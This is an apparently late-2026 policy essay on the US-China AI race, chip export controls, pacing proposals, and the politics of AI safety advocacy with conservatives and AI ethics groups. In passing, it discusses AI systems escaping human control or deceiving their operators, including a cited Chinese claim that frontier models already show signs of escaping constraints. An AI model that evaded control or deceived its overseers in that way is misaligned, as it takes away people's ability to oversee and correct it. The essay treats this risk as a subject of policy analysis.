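How much chip export controls matter depends on how soon the most dangerous AI systems arrive. In December 2025, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which Jake Sullivan called "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* replied that the critics' fears depended on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, being close, and that progress seemed to have plateaued. The conditional argument is reasonable, but the plateau did not last. By September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) was reporting that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since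 roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations with China.

### Winning first in order to be careful

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024. Its chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, gives the fullest version of the argument that the United States must win the AI race before it can be careful about safety.

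Aschenbrenner began with military power. In the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed much of the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 soldiers. He thought superintelligent systems would speed up research so much that a lead of one to three years in building them could be as decisive, perhaps even against nuclear weapons. He expected China to compete seriously once its leaders understood this. China could already make adequate chips, had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire United States has, and could steal the best American ideas from poorly guarded laboratories.

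Aschenbrenner also thought superhuman systems might be very hard to control. The United States might have to stop development for six months at the most dangerous point, or give much of its computing power to safety research. He argued that a country only two months ahead would not dare do this, but one about two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. He dismissed an early safety treaty as "fanciful". In his account, once it was clear that China would lose, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous systems.

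The policy is to develop AI quickly now and slow down later. Aschenbrenner wanted the largest computing clusters to be built in America, laboratories to be secured against spies, and AI companies to work with the armed forces. He seems to have believed this, though Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

Dario Amodei proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under what he called an entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly and deny its adversaries the same resources. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to a widening circle of countries that supported its aims. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes the further hope that AI would break through censorship and help Chinese citizens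 bring about democratic reform themselves. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was against America's own security interests.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who are often cited together, wanted a lead over China for different purposes. Amodei's essay was about the good that AI could do, and he valued the lead mainly because it would let democracies set the terms. The idea that a lead gives time for safety is much clearer in Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026. It warns that in a close race companies would release models without prudent checks, and governments would hesitate to require such checks.

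The evidence on how Republicans received *Situational Awareness* is mostly indirect. Ivanka Trump recommended it on social media in September 2024. Two months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, appointed by congressional leaders of both parties, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The timing suggests the essay may have had some influence, though Aschenbrenner was far from the only person in Washington talking about a race. On the right, Hanania's *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant* called some of the essay's ideas on laboratory security low-hanging fruit, and its title raised the possibility that the essay would provoke China into competing.

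In January 2025 Amodei and Pottinger (2025) argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that the incoming Trump administration could secure a historic advantage for the free world. Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. That July, according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), Trump said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". He had taken up only the part of the argument about winning. Whether an American lead would also make AI safer depends on the size of the lead, what the United States would do with it, and what China would accept.

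### The size of the lead

The United States is still ahead of China in AI. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models to be at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs, and noted that one had reached GPT-4's level more than a year after OpenAI did. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more.

Such estimates are uncertain, as Anthropic conceded. They may also be getting harder to make, because Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping more of their best models proprietary.

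The American lead over China is far bigger in chips than in AI models. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay close in models because they have excellent researchers, get around the export controls and train their models on the answers of better ones, a technique called distillation.

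A lead in models may not be the most important one. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should matter more than manufacturing, energy and engineering talent. CFR's *China, United States, and AI Race* describes China's strategy as somewhat different and less focused on chatbots. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence will far outweigh all these other advantages. If so, the lead in models is the right one to measure, and a lead of several months is much closer to the two months he said would leave "no margin at all for safety" than to the two years he wanted.

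A six-month stop could use up most or all of a lead that size. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed the loopholes and stopped distillation. That may be right, but Anthropic is predicting the effects of policies it wants the government to adopt. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

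The number of months between American and Chinese releases is an imperfect guide to how long the Americans could safely wait. If Chinese laboratories learn partly by copying American models, they would have less to copy once the Americans slowed down, so the American lead might last longer than that gap suggests. Benchmark scores can't show whether this effect is large or small.

For misuse, the short gap is a more immediate problem. An American company can spend months adding safeguards to a model that could help with a cyberattack, but once a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of an equally capable model, users can strip out whatever safeguards it has. The American company's caution will have given the world little more than a few months to prepare.

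### Whether the leader would spend it

American companies have recently accepted some delays. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), OpenAI had to stagger the rollout of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 because of the government's concerns, and Trump ended up responsible for an "ad-hoc licensing regime". Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April. These decisions limited who could use a finished model but did not stop either company from training the next one.

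On November 30, Anthropic came closer to using its lead to slow down. It announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, several times longer than his company's voluntary one. Competition probably explains the difference, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its American rivals long before it loses any to China. The United States could therefore use its national lead to slow down only if the government made every leading company wait.

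The government has shown little interest in that. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside Anthropic. His September essay had been better received within the industry, where Altman and Elon Musk both expressed agreement. But Trump responded that week with a series of posts about winning, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump was right.

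The Patriot Post's *AI: Between Two Monsters* (2026), another conservative commentary, observed that Amodei's own argument explains why slowing down is nearly impossible. This is also a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, who tells a government that falling a few months behind could be permanent, then relies on it to give up six months voluntarily. Officials who believed the warning would want to keep every month they had, at least until they were sure of victory, which would be hard to judge.

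### Whether China would agree to limits

Aschenbrenner thought an AI safety treaty would be unstable even if Chinese leaders feared catastrophe. Two governments worried enough to sign one would also understand what the winner stood to gain, and each would fear a secret crash programme by the other. The arms-control agreements of the 1980s were stable because both sides kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a few hidden ones made no difference. With AI, a country that cheated and got a few months ahead might gain a decisive advantage. A treaty would therefore depend on enforcement as well as on China's willingness to accept limits.

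The evidence on China's willingness to address AI risks has changed a good deal since 2023. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November, and a year later Xi Jinping agreed with Biden that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 China published the third version of its AI safety framework. It explicitly names loss of control and malicious use, according to the governance expert Nicolas Miailhe, whom Zhang (2026) interviewed in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("Miailhe: if AI had a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?").

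Xi visited Washington the same month, and he and Trump agreed there to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The channel could help keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

Chinese officials were also dismissive at times. Amodei's September essay proposed eventually coordinating with China but asked Washington not to sell it powerful chips. Stan reported that China's commerce ministry called this further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing as rejecting American "fearmongering" about AI destroying humanity and worrying more that people would use the technology to tear society apart.

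The strongest official language came on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan added that no country could contain such risks alone, and that governments should set red lines and keep AI under human control.

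According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese opinion, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest statement on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It may reflect only the journal's view. Qing Yuan did not call for slower development and wanted governments to leave industry room to experiment. Qing Yuan also condemned unilateral export controls and suggested building trust first on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. Meanwhile, the heads of Chinese laboratories were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and one laboratory, Zhipu, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

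Three days after the *Qiushi* essay, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He softened this the next day, saying he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

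It is no longer reasonable to assume that China would refuse every limit on AI. It is unknown whether China would accept a limit that hurt it, such as a cap on training, because neither government has publicly offered the other one. There has been even less progress on enforcement. Statements by Chinese officials that AI must stay under human control do not help an inspector find a hidden data centre, so Aschenbrenner's worry about cheating still stands. But that worry supports working on verification at least as much as it supports racing.

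Export controls complicate any deal with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the United States seeking coordination with China while "holding the line" on chips. Washington could instead trade the controls away, but that would give up much of the lead that was supposed to persuade China to negotiate.

### An AI that nobody controls

In June 2025 Mark Beall, a co-author of the Gladstone action plan, told a House committee on competition with China that the race to superintelligence was "humanity against time and our own creation" rather than a typical race between two nations (Beall, 2025). If any nation built superintelligence under present conditions, he said, it could cause an existential crisis, particularly if that nation was hostile.

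Americans fear a Chinese superintelligence because they might lose the power to run their own country. They would lose it just as surely to a system that escaped from a laboratory in California. But the two outcomes could be equally bad without being equally likely, so someone who thinks loss of control is very improbable can accept the comparison and still worry mostly about China.

Beall's wording suited a committee preoccupied with China, but he probably believed what he said, since he had given loss of control equal weight in the Gladstone plan a year earlier. Others tailored the message more heavily. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) appealed to Trump's taste for deals and his hopes of a Nobel Peace Prize when it urged him to prevent a superintelligence race with China. AE Studio, a software company, has also used the sovereignty argument with conservatives. An opinion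 piece in The Western Journal, a conservative site, went further. It compared two beliefs, that superintelligence is easy to control and that China wants it, to the domino theory that helped take America into Vietnam.

Under the sovereignty claim, American laboratories need the same precautions as Chinese ones. The claim supports slowing down, or at least going no further until developers can show they have control.

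Aschenbrenner could agree with almost all of this, since he too feared losing control, but he wanted the United States to win first and take the most demanding precautions afterwards. That order makes sense only if the lead will be long enough, the government will give some of it up, and no adequate agreement is possible beforehand. Neither Toner, Xiao and Ding's claim about regulation nor Beall's claim about sovereignty depends on any of these conditions. Someone who accepts both claims can favour regulating American companies and negotiating with China now, without believing that anyone has to win first. They can also support export controls, because slower progress in China gives everyone more time.

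The claim about regulation shares a weakness with the argument for winning first, because both rely on China being behind. The gap seems to have narrowed since Toner and her colleagues made that claim, but regulation requires a much smaller lead. Reporting, testing and better security might delay an American model by weeks, and a country several months ahead would still be ahead after that. A six-month stop would risk far more, because it would come when, on Aschenbrenner's own account, a few months could decide everything.

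## Keeping a distance from AI ethics groups

Advocates had begun to describe the danger in terms of security and China, but some people in AI safety thought the choice of allies mattered just as much. They advised AI safety groups to keep their distance from AI ethics groups, because a Republican who accepts that AI could help terrorists may still refuse to support a bill if he recognizes its other backers from fights over race and policing. The two communities were already quarrelling at the time.

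### The quarrel between the two communities

AI ethics grew out of critical theory, the social study of science and work on fairness in algorithms. Its researchers often study harm to people with little power to object, such as job applicants rejected by a biased program. AI safety researchers draw on older theoretical work about controlling machines. Many came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and often gives great weight to future generations.

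Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, collected the complaints on both sides. Ethics researchers thought that the case for extinction rested on hype and probabilities nobody had evidence for. They saw AI safety as a well-connected circle, mostly of white men from elite universities, who were free to worry about extinction because lesser harms from AI were unlikely to affect them. They also thought it was taking money and officials' attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. Companies had penalized some ethics researchers for raising these harms, and often the same companies now professed great concern about catastrophe.

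Safety researchers complained that their critics dismissed the risk of losing control of AI without giving arguments. Critics called language models "spicy autocorrect", compared worry about extinction to a religion, and traced the field back to eugenics. People who had warned of what they sincerely believed was an emergency felt that doing so was hurting them socially and professionally.

The pause letter of March 2023 made this dispute public, because ethics researchers objected that it stressed speculative risks and neglected harms the industry was already causing. In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, which argues for taking extinction seriously, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives" were not constructive.

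A factual disagreement was behind the insults. Bristow and her colleagues think the communities differ most basically over how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who puts the chance near zero will see money spent on the risk as wasted, and may start to question the spenders' motives. People on both the left and the right hold each view, so the disagreement isn't partisan in itself.

### What keeping a distance means

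People who advised distance reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Conservatives regard work on bias as left-wing.
2. If AI safety groups work closely with AI ethics groups, conservatives will come to regard AI safety as left-wing too.
3. AI safety can better afford to lose the ethics groups than to lose Republicans.

People who favored keeping a distance from AI ethics groups did not all want the same thing. Open opposition means criticizing AI ethics in public, perhaps to reassure conservatives. Neutrality means taking no position on bias. Non-association means avoiding joint letters and shared campaigns with ethics groups, but a group that does this can still criticize a biased hiring program. A neutral group, in turn, can still work with an ethics organization on a bill about something other than bias.

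The three premises do not justify open opposition. A safety group that attacked bias research would take a side in the dispute it wanted to avoid, and Democrats would notice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) adds that hostile exchanges drive away newcomers and people with mixed views. It also warns that refusing to engage leaves each community with a caricature of the other. That harm is to research, though, and an advocate might accept it to win votes.

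### Harris's speech and Biden's order

The best evidence that the public was coming to see the two causes as one came from the Biden administration. On November 1, 2023, the day before she attended Britain's AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London. Her speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), began with cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons, which people often called existential threats because they could endanger humanity. She described these threats as profound, then turned to harms that "to many people, also feel existential".

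She gave four examples: a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, an abusive partner threatens a woman with faked explicit photographs, biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison, and people can no longer tell fact from fiction, which she called existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". In the same speech she announced the AI Safety Institute.

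Harris did not dismiss catastrophe, and her wider definition was a reasonable way for a politician to address two groups of supporters at once. But it gave conservatives reason to think that "AI safety" meant the whole Democratic agenda on technology. AE Studio, a software company that courted conservatives, later complained that the left had conflated bias with extinction. Harris also left out loss of control, since both of her examples of danger to all humanity involved misuse.

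Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days earlier, with a section headed "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights". In it, Biden directed the attorney general to coordinate enforcement of existing civil rights laws where AI was involved, including in criminal justice. In the text the White House published, he also promised to build on his 2023 order about racial equity and to hold developers to standards against unlawful discrimination. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on how agencies use AI in decisions about government benefits, and to a final rule against discrimination in health programmes.

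Much of this only applied old laws to new software, but it meant that the requirement to report large training runs was in the same document as a racial equity policy that most Republicans opposed.

### The Republican platform

The Republican Party (2024) pledged in the economy chapter of its July platform to repeal Biden's "dangerous" executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The party instead supported AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. It did not identify the left-wing ideas or make an exception for the reporting rule.

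Someone who believed the second premise would have predicted this. Republicans applied the label to the whole order, and when Trump revoked it, he ended the measures against catastrophe along with everything else in it. Three days later he signed the *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sought AI systems free from ideological bias. So the complaint about left-wing ideas was probably more than campaign talk.

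But Republicans had other reasons to repeal the order. Their first complaint was that it hindered innovation, and they could say the same of a duty to report training runs, whatever else the order contained. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the platform was an unsurprising backlash against making AI law "by executive decree". That objection to how Biden acted would also apply to an order confined to weapons and loss of control.

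A narrower executive order would have given Republicans one fewer reason to repeal it, and some of them might have asked to keep the reporting rule, but nobody can know whether it would have survived. Keeping a distance from ethics groups could not have produced a narrower order. Biden decided to address equity and extinction in one document, and Harris decided to call both safety. Advocates could refuse to sign a joint letter, but they had no comparable way to stop a friendly administration from combining the causes.

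### What conservatives thought of bias and safety

If conservatives do regard work on bias as left-wing, they should be less enthusiastic about it than about safety. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. The two researchers expected Republicans to oppose adjusting AI systems to reduce bias, but to be more accepting of adjustments for safety, since these fit conservative ideas about security and protection.

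Survey respondents rated how important various features were in choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 to 7. Americans gave high average ratings both to measures to stop the AI from producing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content" (5.65) and to efforts to find and reduce bias so that the service treated different groups fairly (5.54).

The American results only partly fit the expectation. Ratings of bias reduction fell by about 0.11 points with each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale, so a very conservative person would rate it about two-thirds of a point lower than a very liberal one. Ratings of safety fell by 0.04 points a step, which could easily be due to chance. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not test whether the two drops differed, and their margins of error overlap.

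Party made no significant difference to either rating in the United States once the analysis controlled for how liberal or conservative each person was. Republicans and Democrats may still have disagreed, because any difference explained by ideology would not show up as a party difference. The analysis also compared people who leaned Democratic with everyone else, including independents.

Conservatives in 2024 were less supportive than liberals of reducing bias, but the gap was modest and the public as a whole approved. This only weakly supports the first premise, and the respondents were thinking as customers, who might want a fair chatbot and still resent a federal rule requiring one. The safety question was also about harmful content, so the answers are little evidence of how conservatives would react to rules against loss of control.

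Politicians were more polarized, but even they did not treat every present harm as a left-wing issue. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* summarizes an opening statement by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican. Cruz accused big technology companies and the "Radical Left" of working together to regulate AI. In the same statement, he praised the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bipartisan bill against faked and non-consensual pornography, which was one of the harms Harris had called existential. The first premise is therefore much more plausible for racial bias than for AI ethics groups' work as a whole.

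### Whether the label would have stuck anyway

A harder problem for the advice is that opponents might have called AI safety left-wing whatever its advocates did. An investor who objects to regulation has no reason to care whether safety or ethics advocates proposed it, and some opponents clearly made no distinction between the two. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, mention a manifesto popular in Silicon Valley in which a venture capitalist listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "social responsibility" together under the heading "The Enemy".

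Cruz's inquiries are more informative, because he went after several organizations with different ties. One concerned a programme that lets outside bodies pay the salaries of government staff. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he complained that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had used it to place associates in a White House office that worked on "algorithmic discrimination", a term Cruz called alarmist and a pretext for censorship. He also objected to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a leader of effective altruism, paying AI staff at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. Cruz put the two groups of staff in one complaint, although they were separate and had different aims, and some of the second group worked in security agencies.

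In September 2024, Senator Cruz wrote to RAND, a research organization known for its work for the American military, about its part in drafting Biden's executive order on AI. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reproduces the charge that this work served Harris's "censorship agenda". RAND is not an AI ethics group, and its history of defence work did not protect it from this charge, so refusing to sign letters with bias researchers seems unlikely to protect other organizations.

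Cruz had better evidence against another target, the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that had joined a consortium attached to the AI Safety Institute. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, he presented the consortium as a step towards policing speech for "left-wing arbiters". The consortium had asked its members to promote fairness, and the forum had publicly praised the administration's equity principles. This evidence fell well short of supporting Cruz's conclusion about censorship, but the connection he drew between safety and equity was real.

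Cruz made a different accusation against the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that works largely on advanced AI. He asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups, including the centre, had failed to register as foreign agents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* describes Europeans trying to hamstring American AI.

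These cases suggest that the left-wing label did spread by association, as the second premise holds, but mostly through Biden's order and the agencies carrying it out. Where there was no link to equity, Cruz objected on other grounds. The cases all come from one senator who opposed most AI regulation, so they can't show how a Republican less opposed to regulation would have reacted. Hawley, for example, kept working with Blumenthal.

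Some conservatives applied the "woke" label more carefully. After Trump issued an order against "woke AI" in government contracts, the R Street Institute's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* called state laws such as Colorado's, signed in May 2024 to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a more serious threat. A safety group that stayed out of the Colorado fight would have avoided this criticism. Keeping a distance from ethics groups could help with conservatives who dislike bias rules in particular, but it would do little to persuade people who object to regulating AI at all, and they had the most money to spend on the issue.

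### The case for a coalition

In 2023, some members of the effective altruism community called instead for a common front with the AI ethics community against the companies developing the most powerful systems. In their view, it hardly mattered politically whether a language model was a "stochastic parrot", a program that strings words together without understanding them, or an early form of superintelligence. A few companies were imposing risks on everybody else without asking, and the remedy was to take power away from them. Both communities could want slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny, each for its own reasons. Much smaller coalitions had held back research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight.

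This argument works best for policies that limit all large developers. It works less well where the two views of the problem call for different policies. Many people worried about extinction preferred to have few developers, which was also part of the safety case for export controls. For someone mainly worried about corporate power, having few developers is close to the worst outcome. Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype will not put much political effort into a treaty with China to contain it.

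Arnold and Toner proposed something more modest in August 2024. Both worked at CSET, and they thought that the technology companies had recovered from their surprise at lawmakers' interest and had pulled ahead, helped by the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists". They looked for measures that would satisfy each community on its own terms:

- better pay and faster hiring, so that government agencies have staff who understand AI
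- more research on how to measure what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are
- independent auditors, with a public body to oversee them like the one that oversees auditors of company accounts
- a public system for recording AI accidents, with powers to investigate
- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management for high-stakes systems
- clear rules on who pays when AI causes harm

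People can support AI audits without agreeing on whether extinction is likely. The same audit office could check a hiring program for bias and a frontier model for its ability to deceive the people running it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later found similar common ground in research when they compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and harm already done, and the safety papers with risks from future capabilities, but concerns about transparency, irreproducible results and inadequate governance appeared in both.

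Arnold and Toner admitted that the list has limits. It contains no licensing requirement, no cap on computing power and no way to stop a dangerous training run, so someone who expects loss of control within a few years would regard it as a beginning at best. Its advantage is that the two communities could campaign for most of it separately. A safety group can tell Republicans that independent audits protect national security, while a civil rights group tells Democrats that they detect discrimination. This is compatible with non-association, and the groups would give up only joint events such as press conferences.

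Bristow and her colleagues' deeper objection to distance was that the picture of two camps was false. Open-source developers, computer security professionals, libertarians and people outside rich countries all have views on AI that fit neither camp, and many researchers worry about both bias and extinction. As of 2024, the division between the camps did not match the one between the political parties. Political scientists have found that conflict gets worse when people's disagreements all divide them along the same lines, and Bristow and her colleagues feared that treating the camps as real would help make them real. They recommended "surprising validators", people who say publicly that the other side is right about something.

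They were probably right about the researchers, but it is less clear that a congressional office would notice. A staffer with ten minutes to judge a bill will look at who endorsed it, and a list of familiar progressive groups will mean more to her than the range of opinion in the field. Still, their warning applies strongly to open opposition. If AI safety groups publicly rejected bias research, they would tell both parties that concern about AI comes in a left-wing and a right-wing version.

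The third premise depends on how much the ethics groups could help or hurt a bill. They have no votes in Congress, and Democrats who listen to them already tend to favour regulation, so losing their help might do little harm. Turning them into opponents could do a good deal more. A Democrat who hears from civil rights organizations that a safety bill is a gift to the big AI companies has a respectable reason to vote against it.

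### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

The ethics researchers' complaint about attention was the largest obstacle to any coalition, and part of it is testable. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American. They assigned each person to read either no headlines or five news headlines with opening lines on one of three topics: existential threats, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups differed in content but not in tone.

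People then rated several possible outcomes. Reading about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably lower concern about other outcomes, including immediate harms. If talk of extinction were a distraction, those who read about it should have become less concerned about immediate harms than those who read nothing. In the first experiment, reading about existential threats even raised people's view of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points, although the evidence for this was weaker in the third.

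In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was borderline significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants. The three experiments had 69 preregistered hypotheses, so an occasional chance result is to be expected. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

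A much smaller survey, a course project with 82 respondents, also found that concern about AI safety did not crowd out concern about bias. People who worried more about safety tended to worry more about bias too, and those who answered questions about safety first were, if anything, more supportive of policy against bias. With so few respondents, this is only weak evidence.

These experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. Ethics researchers were at least as worried about grants, jobs and regulators' time, where attention is limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point and treats the question about institutions as open. The limited evidence from 2023 shows little sign that funding collapsed. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns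 against biased AI, $1.33 million, more than twice its 2021 grant. In London, Harris announced that ten foundations had committed $200 million to work on rights, discrimination and related issues. These figures can't rule out that the foundations would have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

Advocates for a coalition could use these findings to reassure potential allies, but the findings are not evidence of how Republicans would see the alliance.

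### Later arguments

As Republicans took power, some advocates settled on neutrality. They wanted AI safety groups to avoid acting as part of the ethics movement or seeming to compete with it, since a public quarrel would also draw AI into the culture war. Neutrality is harder to practise when a bill contains both safety tests and rules against discrimination, because a group has to support it, oppose it or stay silent, and each choice will look partisan to somebody.

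*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, extends the argument beyond ethics. It compares AI safety advocates to an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit the Earth, but posts about zoning reform between television appearances. People would soon wonder how seriously she took the asteroid. The author accepts that AI safety is political, because it asks governments to regulate rich companies and sign treaties, but argues that its advocates should take no public position on anything they don't need for that purpose, such as housing, immigration or the Middle East. The author thinks climate activists helped their opponents by taking up every other progressive cause, which led sceptical Republicans to see climate policy as part of a package they disliked.

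The rule is easy to follow when the second cause is zoning. Bias is a harder case, because the same law may well require audits for both bias and catastrophic risk. In the comments on the essay, one reader thought the community's aversion to the left had done real damage, because people with left-wing instincts would have distrusted the profit motive and stayed out of the companies now racing one another. Someone replied that much of the left considered AI a scam and would make a poor ally for a movement that expects AI to transform the world.

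Others wanted AI safety to become a mass movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* contrasts widespread public anger about AI with a San Francisco protest in March 2026 that drew a couple of hundred people at most. In the article, Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, argued that Congress would legislate on AI one way or another, and that organized constituencies would decide what the law contained. Extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in a poll by the Seismic Foundation, so he and others wanted to begin with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing messages on 1,063 people, but Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, so this is not independent support.

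This coalition would differ from the one people proposed in 2023. Job losses and children's safety were already among Hawley's priorities at the first Senate hearings, and neither is identified with one party as racial equity is. An advocate could accept the argument for keeping away from bias research and still join parents worried about chatbots.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objected that a movement that took up every concern about AI would end up dropping extinction risk. The measures that attract popular support, such as a halt to new data centres or rules to protect children, are not necessarily the ones that would prevent a catastrophe. He also thought AI safety's main assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both. Something similar to what he feared happened to loss of control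 in the four senators' bill. McCoy answered that voters who start with present harms can still believe in Skynet. That may be true, but a legislator could satisfy parents with a law about chatbots and never require tests of whether a frontier model will obey its developers.

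## Recruiting conservative messengers

Keeping a distance from AI ethics groups might remove one reason for conservatives to distrust AI safety, but some advocates thought that getting conservatives to listen depended on who was speaking. Hardly anyone in the AI safety community was conservative, so these advocates looked for ways to reach conservatives through people those conservatives already trusted.

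### Why the speaker matters

Voters who rely on trusted politicians to judge technical questions can also rely on other speakers, if they think the speaker knows the subject and is on their side. A Republican who hears another Republican warn about extinction from AI has less reason to suspect that the warning is a pretext for regulating the whole technology industry.

Support from a speaker who argues against type can also be stronger evidence that a danger is real than support from several eager backers. As a hypothetical example, suppose a senator who likes regulation has a 90% chance of supporting an AI safety bill if the danger is real and a 70% chance if it isn't. A listener learns little from his support, since he would probably have given it anyway. For a senator who dislikes regulation, the chances might be 40% and 5%. Her support is eight times as likely if the danger is real, compared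 with about 1.3 times for his.

The two advantages can conflict, because a politician who breaks with the party often enough no longer seems to belong to it. Mitt Romney was a Republican who argued for regulation, but he had voted to convict Trump in both impeachment trials, so Trump's supporters were unlikely to see him as one of their own. Experiments can measure how much the speaker matters, but people debating this in 2023 and 2024 relied mostly on intuition and their own meetings.

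Proposals for reaching conservatives on AI risk took three forms. The first was for experts to go on conservative programmes and say what they said everywhere else. This requires no new arguments, and the expert benefits from the host's credibility. The second was for advocates who weren't conservative to learn to make the case in conservative terms, which changes the message but still leaves an outsider delivering it. The third was for conservatives who already believed the case to make it themselves. This solves the problem of trust, but they may also want different policies.

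### Whether Yudkowsky should go on Glenn Beck's programme

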